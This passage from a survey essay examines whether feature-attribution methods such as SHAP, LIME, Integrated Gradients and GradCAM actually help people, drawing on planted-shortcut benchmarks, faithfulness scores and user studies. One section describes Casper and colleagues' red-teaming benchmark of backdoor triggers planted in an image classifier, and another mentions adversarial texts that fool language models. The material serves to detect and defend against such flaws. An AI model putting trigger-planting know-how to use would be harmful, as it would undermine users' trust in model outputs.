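| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.53 | 0.49, 0.48 | 0.76, 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.46 | 0.47, 0.41 | 0.79, 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81, 0.61 | 0.76, 0.63 | 0.88, 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal map on all three datasets, even though its maps barely change when a network loses its upper layers. It also marked the tag strongly when the model didn't use it. The difference between a method's scores on the model that uses the tag and the one that doesn't is a better guide, because a developer needs the map to change when the model's behaviour does. By that measure, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did about equally well on hand X-rays, and no method distinguished the models by more than 0.07 on dog photographs. The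 axioms don't predict either ranking. All the methods performed poorly on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

A developer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can check without attributions, by adding the tag to some images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers used this test to establish which models relied on the tag. Attributions are therefore least needed for the task they do best, which is confirming a suspicion.

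To simulate a developer unaware of the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on images without it. They concluded that the methods would not alert such a developer, but their measurements don't fully support this. On hand X-rays, the similarity between the two models' Integrated Gradients maps was only 0.35, so the maps did differ. We can't tell whether the tag caused the difference without knowing how much the maps of two normal models differ.

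In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) found a more serious problem with such similarity measures. In a test on simple drawn shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored above 0.96 on all of them, almost as high as perfect heat maps. They proposed training a classifier to decide from a heat map whether the model behind it uses a shortcut. For each of three shortcuts, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, and held out 30 from each group to test the classifier. The classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time. On images of the affected class without the planted signal, the hard case for a person, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

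So the heat maps contain information about shortcuts, often in a form that people can't see. But the classifier was trained on examples from 70 models with exactly the same shortcut. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find one from the heat maps.

Adebayo and colleagues tested discovery more directly by asking 200 people, half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave a classifier that used one a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation. SmoothGrad made them more hesitant, but they didn't reject the model. Even participants who had been warned gave a median of 3 with SmoothGrad. Participants rejected the model only when they had been warned and saw an explanation that measures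 how much the model uses a concept the user names in advance.

### Keywords that give away the answer

Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut in text. In the first, one invented word determined the label. In the second, the word determined the label only if a second one appeared in the same passage. In the third, two words always appeared and their order determined the label. These imitate real shortcuts, such as when film-review classifiers learn to ignore most of a review that contains "3 out of 10", where the 3 means little by itself.

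They tested an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order, and BERT, a language model that processes all the words at once. The table shows the share of the planted words that each method ranked at the top on short film-review sentences.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
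| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, placeholder words as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the planted words in the two-word shortcuts. On the LSTM, different methods were best for a word in context and for word order. A developer who tested methods only on single words would have had no reason to prefer any of the last four for an LSTM.

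The axioms predicted the ranking badly. Integrated Gradients satisfies all five, but it did worse on BERT than a gradient score that doesn't satisfy completeness. How the gradient was reduced to one score per word mattered far more, though it seems like a minor choice. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, so a word's gradient is also a list. The table uses the length of the gradient vector. Averaging its entries instead lowered the precision for single words on BERT from 0.99 to about 0.4.

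With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine tests on BERT. This is probably because BERT rescales each word's vector to a standard size in its first layer. Shrinking the vectors then hardly changes the output until they are almost zero, and a sum over 100 or even 1,000 points along the path can miss that change. If so, the computed scores also fail completeness, although the exact integral satisfies it.

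People also treat attention weights, which a network uses to combine information from different words, as a measure of each word's importance. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. The model was over 97% accurate, so it had to be using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words.

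### When scores follow brightness

A heat map can highlight a watermark even if the classifier has not learned that the watermark predicts anything. *Feature salience* (February 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers trained networks on 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs in three versions. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark was uninformative. In the third, none did. The performance of networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), which shows that they had used the watermark.

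The researchers then made heat maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP and three other methods. Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average score when the watermark was there, and about the average score when it wasn't. The watermark's presence accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in these scores, while whether it had been informative or uninformative during training accounted for at most 3%. The watermark scored highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

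The methods' axioms made little difference, since complete and incomplete methods failed in much the same way. But completeness and the baseline help explain a strange result. The researchers reversed the colour code, so that 0 stood for white instead of black, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed equally well, but SHAP now gave the watermarked area lower scores when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks.

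For a linear model, a complete method's score is the weight times the distance from the baseline. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of 1. With a baseline of zero (black), it scores 0.9. In the reversed code, its value is 0.1 and its weight is $-1$, so with a baseline of zero (now white), it scores $-0.1$. The model is still the same function of the picture, but the baseline has changed from a black image to a white one. A user who kept black as the baseline would get 0.9 both times. The axioms therefore require this change in score, which shows how easily a default baseline can make a bright watermark look important.

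The heat maps may still reflect the model, because a bright watermark can change the output of a network trained without one. The performance of those networks did drop slightly when watermarks appeared. A high score may therefore correctly describe that prediction, but a developer can't tell from it whether the network learned a shortcut. The experiment used one small network design and default settings, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other classifiers.

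### A benchmark for tables of numbers

Features in tabular data have no appearance, so salience isn't a problem there. *AGOP-IxG* (May 2026) generated data with 20 features, of which 14 or 15 were pure noise, and measured how well each method's ranking correlated with the features' true importance. The paper proposes a new method, which adjusts the gradient using the directions in which the model's output varied most over the training data, then multiplies the result by the distance from the average.

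| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Among the four older methods, LIME was best on linear data and worst on the rest, where SHAP was best. The new method led on this measure in all three cases and gave the least weight to noise, but LIME and SHAP each narrowly beat it once at picking the most important features. On two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card defaults, the researcher removed the top features, retrained the model and measured the loss of accuracy. Integrated Gradients did best on one dataset and LIME on the other, but the best and worst methods differed by less than 3%.

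SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy the same axioms but ranked differently in the benchmark. On the nonlinear data, Integrated Gradients was also barely better than gradient times input, which isn't complete. However, the benchmark can penalize complete methods, because it defines true importance in nonlinear data as the slope times the distance from the average. For the score $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ at $(1, 1, 0.8)$, with averages of zero, the benchmark's true importances are 1, 1 and 0.8, while the exact Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. By the benchmark's definition, even exact SHAP values would therefore put the wrong feature first. The new method starts from the same product of slope and distance as the benchmark, which may account for some of its lead.

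### Casper's case against attributions for finding flaws

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, has a more basic objection, which would hold even if the scores were accurate. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) point out that an attribution can only describe how a model responds to features in data the user already has. Some of the most worrying flaws appear with inputs that nobody has collected, such as those containing a trigger that an attacker has hidden in the model. If the user does have inputs that expose the flaw, examining the model's predictions on them may work as well as attribution or better.

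They support the argument with a benchmark of 12 triggers planted in an image classifier with 1,000 classes. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face that makes the model label an image as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar's coat, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which makes the model label a photograph as a cicada. The researchers tested 16 attribution methods under generous conditions, using images that already contained a patch. Most struggled to mark the patch better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

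Casper and colleagues prefer feature synthesis, which generates new images that make the model give a chosen output and so needs no examples of the trigger. It is still far from reliable. When they showed the generated images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the real trigger from eight options, people were right no more than half the time on average with any single method. No method revealed the visual styles. Combining the images from all nine methods gave the best results, but not by a statistically significant margin. They concluded that researchers should build a set of tools instead of looking for one that works in every case.

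They said this about feature synthesis, but one can make the same case for attributions. A developer with a million training images can't examine them all, but a bright spot over a watermark on an attribution map may suggest a problem she hadn't thought of. She can then remove the watermark from some images and see whether the predictions change. Casper and colleagues also note that researchers have used attributions to guide searches for altered texts that fool language models.

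I think this reply succeeds for visible shortcuts that are common in the data, and it fits the evidence that attributions often mark a tag when the model uses it. It doesn't help with triggers missing from the data, where Casper's argument is decisive. It also doesn't justify treating heat maps that show no shortcuts as evidence that a model has none, since people can miss blurred backgrounds even when looking for them.

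### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

Most planted features are probably easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly. Their patches and styles changed the prediction in 82% to 100% of test images, while the ordinary objects, which they consider the most realistic triggers, did so in only 31% to 43%. The bird classifiers with random labels could learn only from the planted feature, whereas a real classifier usually combines a shortcut with genuine evidence.

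Planted features also tend to stand out. *Feature salience* warns that a method that favours bright or sharp-edged shapes will do well on a benchmark full of them, whether or not its attributions reflect the model. Some celebrated successes on real data may have the same explanation, because brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue.

For these reasons, a failure on planted features is usually more informative than a success. A method that can't find a large patch in an image is unlikely to find a subtle difference between two hospitals' scanners. But an artificial change may be difficult in a way that natural shortcuts aren't, and Casper and colleagues caution against dismissing a tool because of one benchmark. Bastings and colleagues reduced this risk by also inserting some of their invented words into ordinary passages without changing the labels, so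 that the words alone didn't mark a passage as artificial. For images, *Feature salience* calls for planted features that match their surroundings in brightness and contrast. A method could find such features only by responding to what the model had learned.

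## Helping people predict an image classifier

Researchers can check a heat map against a watermark that they planted, but for an ordinary image classifier they have nothing to check it against. They therefore rely mostly on automatic faithfulness scores, which measure how the model's output changes when they remove the pixels that a method marks as important. For example, *PhaseWin* (2026), which introduces a new way of finding important image regions, uses faithfulness as its primary criterion on every task. Such scores have largely replaced axioms as the usual way to evaluate attribution methods for images. To test whether the scores predict usefulness better than axioms do, experimenters can show people heat maps and ask them what the classifier will do with the next image.

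### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two most popular scores. The deletion score covers the pixels with a plain colour, starting with those rated highest in the heat map, and tracks the model's probability for the class it originally predicted. If the heat map is good, the probability falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. The insertion score starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a good heat map gives a large area.

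Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a photograph showing a wolf. We divide the photograph into four equal patches. The snow contributes 0.5 to this probability, the head 0.3, the body 0.1 and the sky nothing. One heat map ranks the snow first and the head second. Another reverses those two.

| Patches covered | Grey, snow first | Grey, head first | White, snow first | White, head first |
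|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Area under the curve | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The map that correctly ranks the snow first gets the better score with a grey fill but the worse score with a white one, because the model still reacts to a white patch as it does to snow. The deletion score therefore relies on the fill removing the information in a patch and adding nothing that the model reacts to. It also uses only the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Completeness constrains the sum of the attributions, so it can't improve a method's deletion score unless it happens to change that order.

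Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image because, if the first pixels restored to a blank canvas form an oval, the classifier may classify it as a balloon. They don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the fill. The insertion ranking was more stable, but its stability came from a flaw in the score. Insertion reached 80% of its total while the images were still very unlike the training data, so it favours maps that quickly make the picture look normal again. None of the existing fills they tried both removed the information and kept the images realistic. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion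 also favours maps that mark a small region sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out ones.

### Retraining the model after removing pixels

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) uses a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", to separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar images. The researchers replace the pixels that an attribution method scores highest in every training and test image with the average colour, train networks from scratch on the altered images, and measure their accuracy. The more the accuracy falls, the better the method.

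On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their network was 76.7% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the images were unfamiliar to the network.

On all three datasets in this test, removing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest hurt accuracy less than removing random ones. The gradient and guided backpropagation also did worse than random removal, and ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help. A variant of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging them did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that Integrated Gradients performed poorly on ROAR despite satisfying its axioms, and gave this as a reason to test methods on benchmarks.

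However, ROAR measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Hooker and colleagues defend retraining with an example that shows this problem. They generate 16 features, only four of which are related to the label, and rank the other 12 as most important. When they remove features in that order without retraining, accuracy falls immediately, but when they retrain, it holds steady until they start removing the four informative features. They conclude that the ranking is wrong and that only ROAR detects this. But all 16 features share some noise, and the original linear model uses the 12 to cancel it, just as the lender's formula used debt to correct the savings balance. The model therefore does depend on the 12, as the test without retraining indicates, even though ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information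 about the label.

Redundancy is another problem, because a retrained network can often use a missing pixel's neighbours instead. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a heat map without consulting the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing can't add information about the model. They traced the effect to a bias towards blurry maps, which probably do well because they remove whole regions, leaving the network no neighbours to learn from.

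### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether a heat map depends on the trained model. They introduced the test of replacing the network's weights with random ones, which guided backpropagation fails. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method gives the same maps for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it can't explain how images relate to labels. For example, if the map of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't show why the scan indicates a disease.

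The gradient and GradCAM passed both tests. The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether its scores were ranked with their signs or by absolute value. When the researchers randomised the top layers, the signed ranking soon became unrelated to the original, but the absolute ranking stayed similar. A viewer could still make out the bird in the map and could easily mistake the map for a genuine explanation.

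Passing the weight test is weak evidence, because a method that used the network's weights to generate a meaningless pattern would also pass. Failing isn't conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and let only one determine the label, guided backpropagation marked the right object and passed. If a picture contains only one object, trained and random networks may both react to it because there is nothing else to react to.

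### Nine scores for the same heat maps

If faithfulness were a single quality, different measures of it should rank methods similarly. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared 15 methods on nine automatic scores, using three photograph datasets, a convolutional network and a more recent vision transformer. The table shows how well the other scores agree with deletion, using rank correlations we calculated from the average results of the 13 versions that they ran on both networks.

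| Score | What it measures | Rank correlation with deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Estimate | Linear correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the drops in output | 0.93 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | The same for random groups of pixels | 0.79 |
| Insertion | How fast the probability recovers | 0.78 |
| Top-K Intersection | Share of the top pixels on the object | 0.74 |
| Pointing Game | Whether the top pixel is on the object | 0.66 |
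| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Share of top pixels on the object, counting as many as the object has | 0.37 |
| RandomLogit | Whether the map changes when one asks about another class | 0.17 |
| Monotonicity Correlation | Agreement between pixel scores and drops in output, by rank | 0.08 |

The evaluation scores agree only in part. Even two measures of how attributions track drops in the model's output can disagree. Faithfulness Estimate nearly reproduces the deletion ranking, while Monotonicity Correlation is almost unrelated to it. Guided backpropagation, which Kavak and Wachinger ran only on the convolutional network, placed its top pixel on the object 84% of the time. But its maps hardly changed when they computed them for a different class, and its Faithfulness Correlation was about zero. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a comparison of 17 methods on 20 scores, warns that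 picking a few scores can bias the result and that reporting only their average makes this worse.

A version of Integrated Gradients that averages over 16 baselines of random noise came first on seven of the nine scores and second on the other two. Ordinary Integrated Gradients, with a black baseline, came twelfth of the 13 methods on deletion. Both satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, so the axioms could not have predicted which would do better.

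The test may favour the winning method, though, because the researchers filled removed pixels with the dataset's average colour. For a linear model, averaging over their noise baselines scores each pixel by its weight times its distance from mid-grey. The average colour of a photograph collection is usually much closer to mid-grey than to black, so these scores nearly equal the drops that the test measures.

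### Teaching people to predict the model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people learn how a classifier behaves. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person took part in one of three scenarios:

- The first was a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves by the background. It comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, where most of the graduate students tested spotted the reliance on snow after seeing explanations.
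- The second was a classifier for leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape.
- The third was a general ImageNet classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

Participants studied five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images, shown without heat maps because those could have revealed the answers. They did this three times, and could look back at the latest five examples. In the husky and fox scenarios, the model was wrong on half the images, so someone who always named the right animal would score 50%.

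Usefulness after $K$ training images is the accuracy of people who saw explanations divided by the accuracy of people who didn't:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr(\text{prediction with explanations} = f(x))}{\Pr(\text{prediction without explanations} = f(x))}.$$

The overall score combines the three sessions, and a value above 1 means that the explanations helped. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas, made without using the model.

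| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last session with the huskies, people who had studied GradCAM's maps correctly predicted the model's output 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without explanations. Yet GradCAM depends on activity inside the network, so it doesn't guarantee even implementation invariance. Integrated Gradients, the only method tested that satisfies completeness, came fourth on huskies and third on leaves.

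The gradient was among the worst methods for huskies and the joint best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this depends on the size of the feature. The gradient tends to break up a large snowy background into scattered specks, but it can trace the veins of a leaf. GradCAM and occlusion produce coarse maps that suit a background better than a vein. This is plausible, but all the methods did about equally well on leaves, and with about 30 people per group, their order there could easily be chance.

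Faithfulness did not predict these results. Colin and colleagues plotted usefulness against the deletion score and found a weak relationship in which more faithful methods were, if anything, less useful. Some of the least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the most faithful. Insertion and μFidelity, which checks whether the summed scores of random groups of pixels match the drops in output, predicted usefulness no better. But each scenario had only six methods, so a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. The experiment shows that one can't rely on the deletion score to find the most useful method, but it doesn't rule out a moderate positive relationship or establish that pursuing faithfulness makes maps less useful.

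### Why no method helped with the foxes

Colin and colleagues considered three explanations for the failure on foxes. The maps there were no less faithful than in the other scenarios, and no more complicated, judging by how well they compressed as image files. The researchers therefore favour the third explanation, that a heat map shows which parts of an image influence the model but not which properties of those parts matter. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model relies on their width, shape or colour.

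To test this, they cut out the areas that each method marked and compared them between the two classes, using a standard measure of visual similarity. The marked areas were more alike for the foxes than for huskies and wolves, as the explanation predicts. The leaves fit the explanation less well, because Integrated Gradients helped people significantly there even though the areas it marked were more alike (0.41) than those any method marked for the foxes. The foxes may also have been hard because a network trained on 1,000 classes may confuse two kinds of fox for many unrelated reasons, which nobody could learn from 15 examples. The husky classifier follows one simple rule about the background.

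The networks in this study, InceptionV1 and ResNet50, date from around 2015. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) later used the same measure with 465 people. It replaced heat maps of whole predictions with visual concepts, which are recurring image regions linked to features inside the network. This method did significantly better than two older concept-based methods on huskies and on a new pair, otters and beavers. With foxes, people without explanations again did best. But they were already right 84% to 89% of the time, compared with about 60% in the original study, which left much less room for improvement. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, also counts how often people pick the class that the model predicts, including when the model is wrong.

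### Deciding whether the classifier is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 non-experts a photograph with ResNet-34's label and confidence level, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a heat map, while others saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The researchers had dropped the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because their heat maps were too noisy to be useful.

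The images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, photographs of dog breeds, and adversarial versions of both, which contain small changes designed to make the classifier fail. Two thirds of the test images were ones the classifier got wrong.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
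| Map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation finds the pixels that best preserve the model's confidence. A separate program that doesn't use the classifier produces the map of the most prominent object. People who saw this map did about as well as people who saw GradCAM, so there is little sign that the GradCAM group benefited from information about this particular model.

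The results differ for natural images weighted by how often each kind occurs. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepts labels above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, people who saw the confidence level were right 84.8% of the time, and heat maps added another 2 to 4 points. On dogs, people shown heat maps did worse than the rule (81.1%), while people shown similar training images did slightly better (82.9%). A heat map that covers a dog's body doesn't help someone who can't tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter. On adversarial dogs, both heat maps and training images tended to make people accept wrong labels, and people did best with the confidence level alone.

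Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores, which measure how well a map matches the box an annotator drew around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet, so the score accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy. For Extremal Perturbation, and for GradCAM on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. Each correlation was calculated across images within one method, and as few as two people saw each image with its map, so noise probably weakened the correlations. None of them involve deletion or insertion scores, although people sometimes cite them as evidence against automatic scores in general.

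*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a wider review, reached a similar conclusion. It examined 68 user studies of heat maps and found that automatic scores typically disagree with the studies' results. How well people did depended surprisingly little on the attribution method and a good deal on the task. If so, even a perfect measure of a method's quality would predict only a small part of its usefulness.

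### What automatic scores can stand for

Petsiuk and colleagues defend automatic scores by arguing that an explanation should describe the model, whatever people think of it. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a heat map should mark the road. Comparing the map with a box around the car would give a correct map a low score, and a viewer might find it unconvincing. An automatic score avoids this bias, and anyone can repeat it on thousands of images without recruiting participants.

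This is a good reason to keep using these tests for questions about the model. Deletion shows whether covering certain pixels with a certain colour changes the output, and randomisation checks can expose methods that mostly trace edges. But none of these tests involves a person who has to understand the map and apply it to new images. Colin and colleagues point out that a complete list of a network's parameters would be a perfectly faithful explanation but useless to anyone.

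Cost is a weaker argument against experiments with people than it sounds. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on people in one scenario costs about $50, whereas Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Deletion and insertion require much less computation than training those networks, so researchers can optimise them directly, as *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) does. A method that wins after such optimisation orders pixels well for that test, but finding out whether its maps help anyone predict the model still requires an experiment with people.

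## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Someone who can predict what a classifier will do still has to decide whether to act on its output. A fraud analyst can see the model's risk score, but she has to decide whether to approve the purchase. An attribution is useful to her only if it helps her do that more accurately or more quickly. Two experiments tested this with the same professional analysts on real purchases, and their conclusions were quite different.

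### Three stages of information

A large online retailer uses a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to estimate the risk that a purchase is fraudulent. The retailer automatically approves most low-risk purchases and declines most high-risk ones, and human analysts review the uncertain cases. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts more information in each of three stages. In the first stage, the analysts saw only data about the purchase, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. In the second, they also saw the model's score. In the third, they also saw an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows an input down each tree and credits each feature with the changes in the average output at the splits that use it. Each explanation listed the six features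 with the largest attribution scores, in red if they raised the estimated risk and in green if they lowered it.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate purchases declined | Seconds per decision | Accuracy if 15% were fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 77% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | 72% |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 80% |
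| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 78% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 79% |

The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. The score made them faster but reduced their accuracy from 62% to 51%, about what they would get by guessing. With explanations, they regained some of the lost accuracy but not all of it. None of the three explanations improved significantly on the score alone, and the drop in accuracy with the score was significant only at the 10% level. All the analysts also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

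A bigger problem is that the researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, while the real rate among the cases that analysts review is about 15%. Analysts who are used to rare fraud approve most of what they see, and in this sample that habit greatly reduced their accuracy. The last column shows their accuracy recalculated for a rate of 15%, assuming that they would have caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of legitimate purchases. They would then have been more accurate with any of the explanations than with the data alone. The finding that they were most accurate without the model therefore seems to depend on the sample's unrealistically high fraud rate.

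### A test closer to the real job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, redesigned the experiment and ran it with the same three analysts on purchases they had not seen before. They kept the real fraud rate and let the analysts escalate a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. The experiment had seven versions of the task, or arms, with 500 purchases in each. Five arms repeated the earlier comparison. In the other two, the analysts saw fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an IP address. If the real explanations helped no more than the fake ones, their content could not be the reason they helped.

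The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, which they call Percent Dollar Regret (PDR). They estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer three times its price. Declining a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its price, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. If $v_i$ is the price of purchase $i$, then

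$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\sum_{\text{approved frauds}} 3v_i + \sum_{\text{declined legitimate}} 0.8\,v_i}{\sum_{\text{all legitimate}} 4v_i}.$$

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 purchases of \$100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. She approves 8 of the frauds and declines 10 legitimate purchases. Her accuracy is 82%, and she loses \$3,200 of a possible \$34,000, or 9.4%. Declining 5 fewer legitimate purchases or catching 5 more frauds would each raise her accuracy to 87%, but the first would reduce the loss to 8.2% and the second to 5.0%. Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any arm.

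| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (PDR) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
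| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts both faster and more accurate. They saved 28 seconds per decision. About 22 of those seconds came from escalating 2.2% of purchases instead of 5.9%, because the study counted every escalation as a correct decision that took 10 extra minutes. Lost revenue didn't fall significantly, because the accuracy gain came almost entirely from declining fewer legitimate purchases, which costs less than approving fraudulent ones.

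Explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' accuracy or reduce the revenue they lost compared with the score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made them significantly slower. SHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, and the analysts performed about as well with fake explanations as with real ones. Real explanations did make them feel better informed. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also lost the most revenue with LIME, though that difference may be due to chance.

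SHAP's axioms could do little to help the analysts. Completeness concerns the sum of all the scores, but the analysts saw only 6 of more than 100 features. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that didn't make sense, while another checked each one against the data. Analysts wanted explanations that were easy to verify and a record of how accurate they had been, and the axioms address neither request.

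### How far the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues use the contrast between the experiments to warn about small design choices. The warning is fair, but they overstate how much the experiments disagree about explanations. They write that the earlier study, by Jesus and colleagues, found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations. Jesus and colleagues actually report that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so neither experiment showed that explanations improve on the score.

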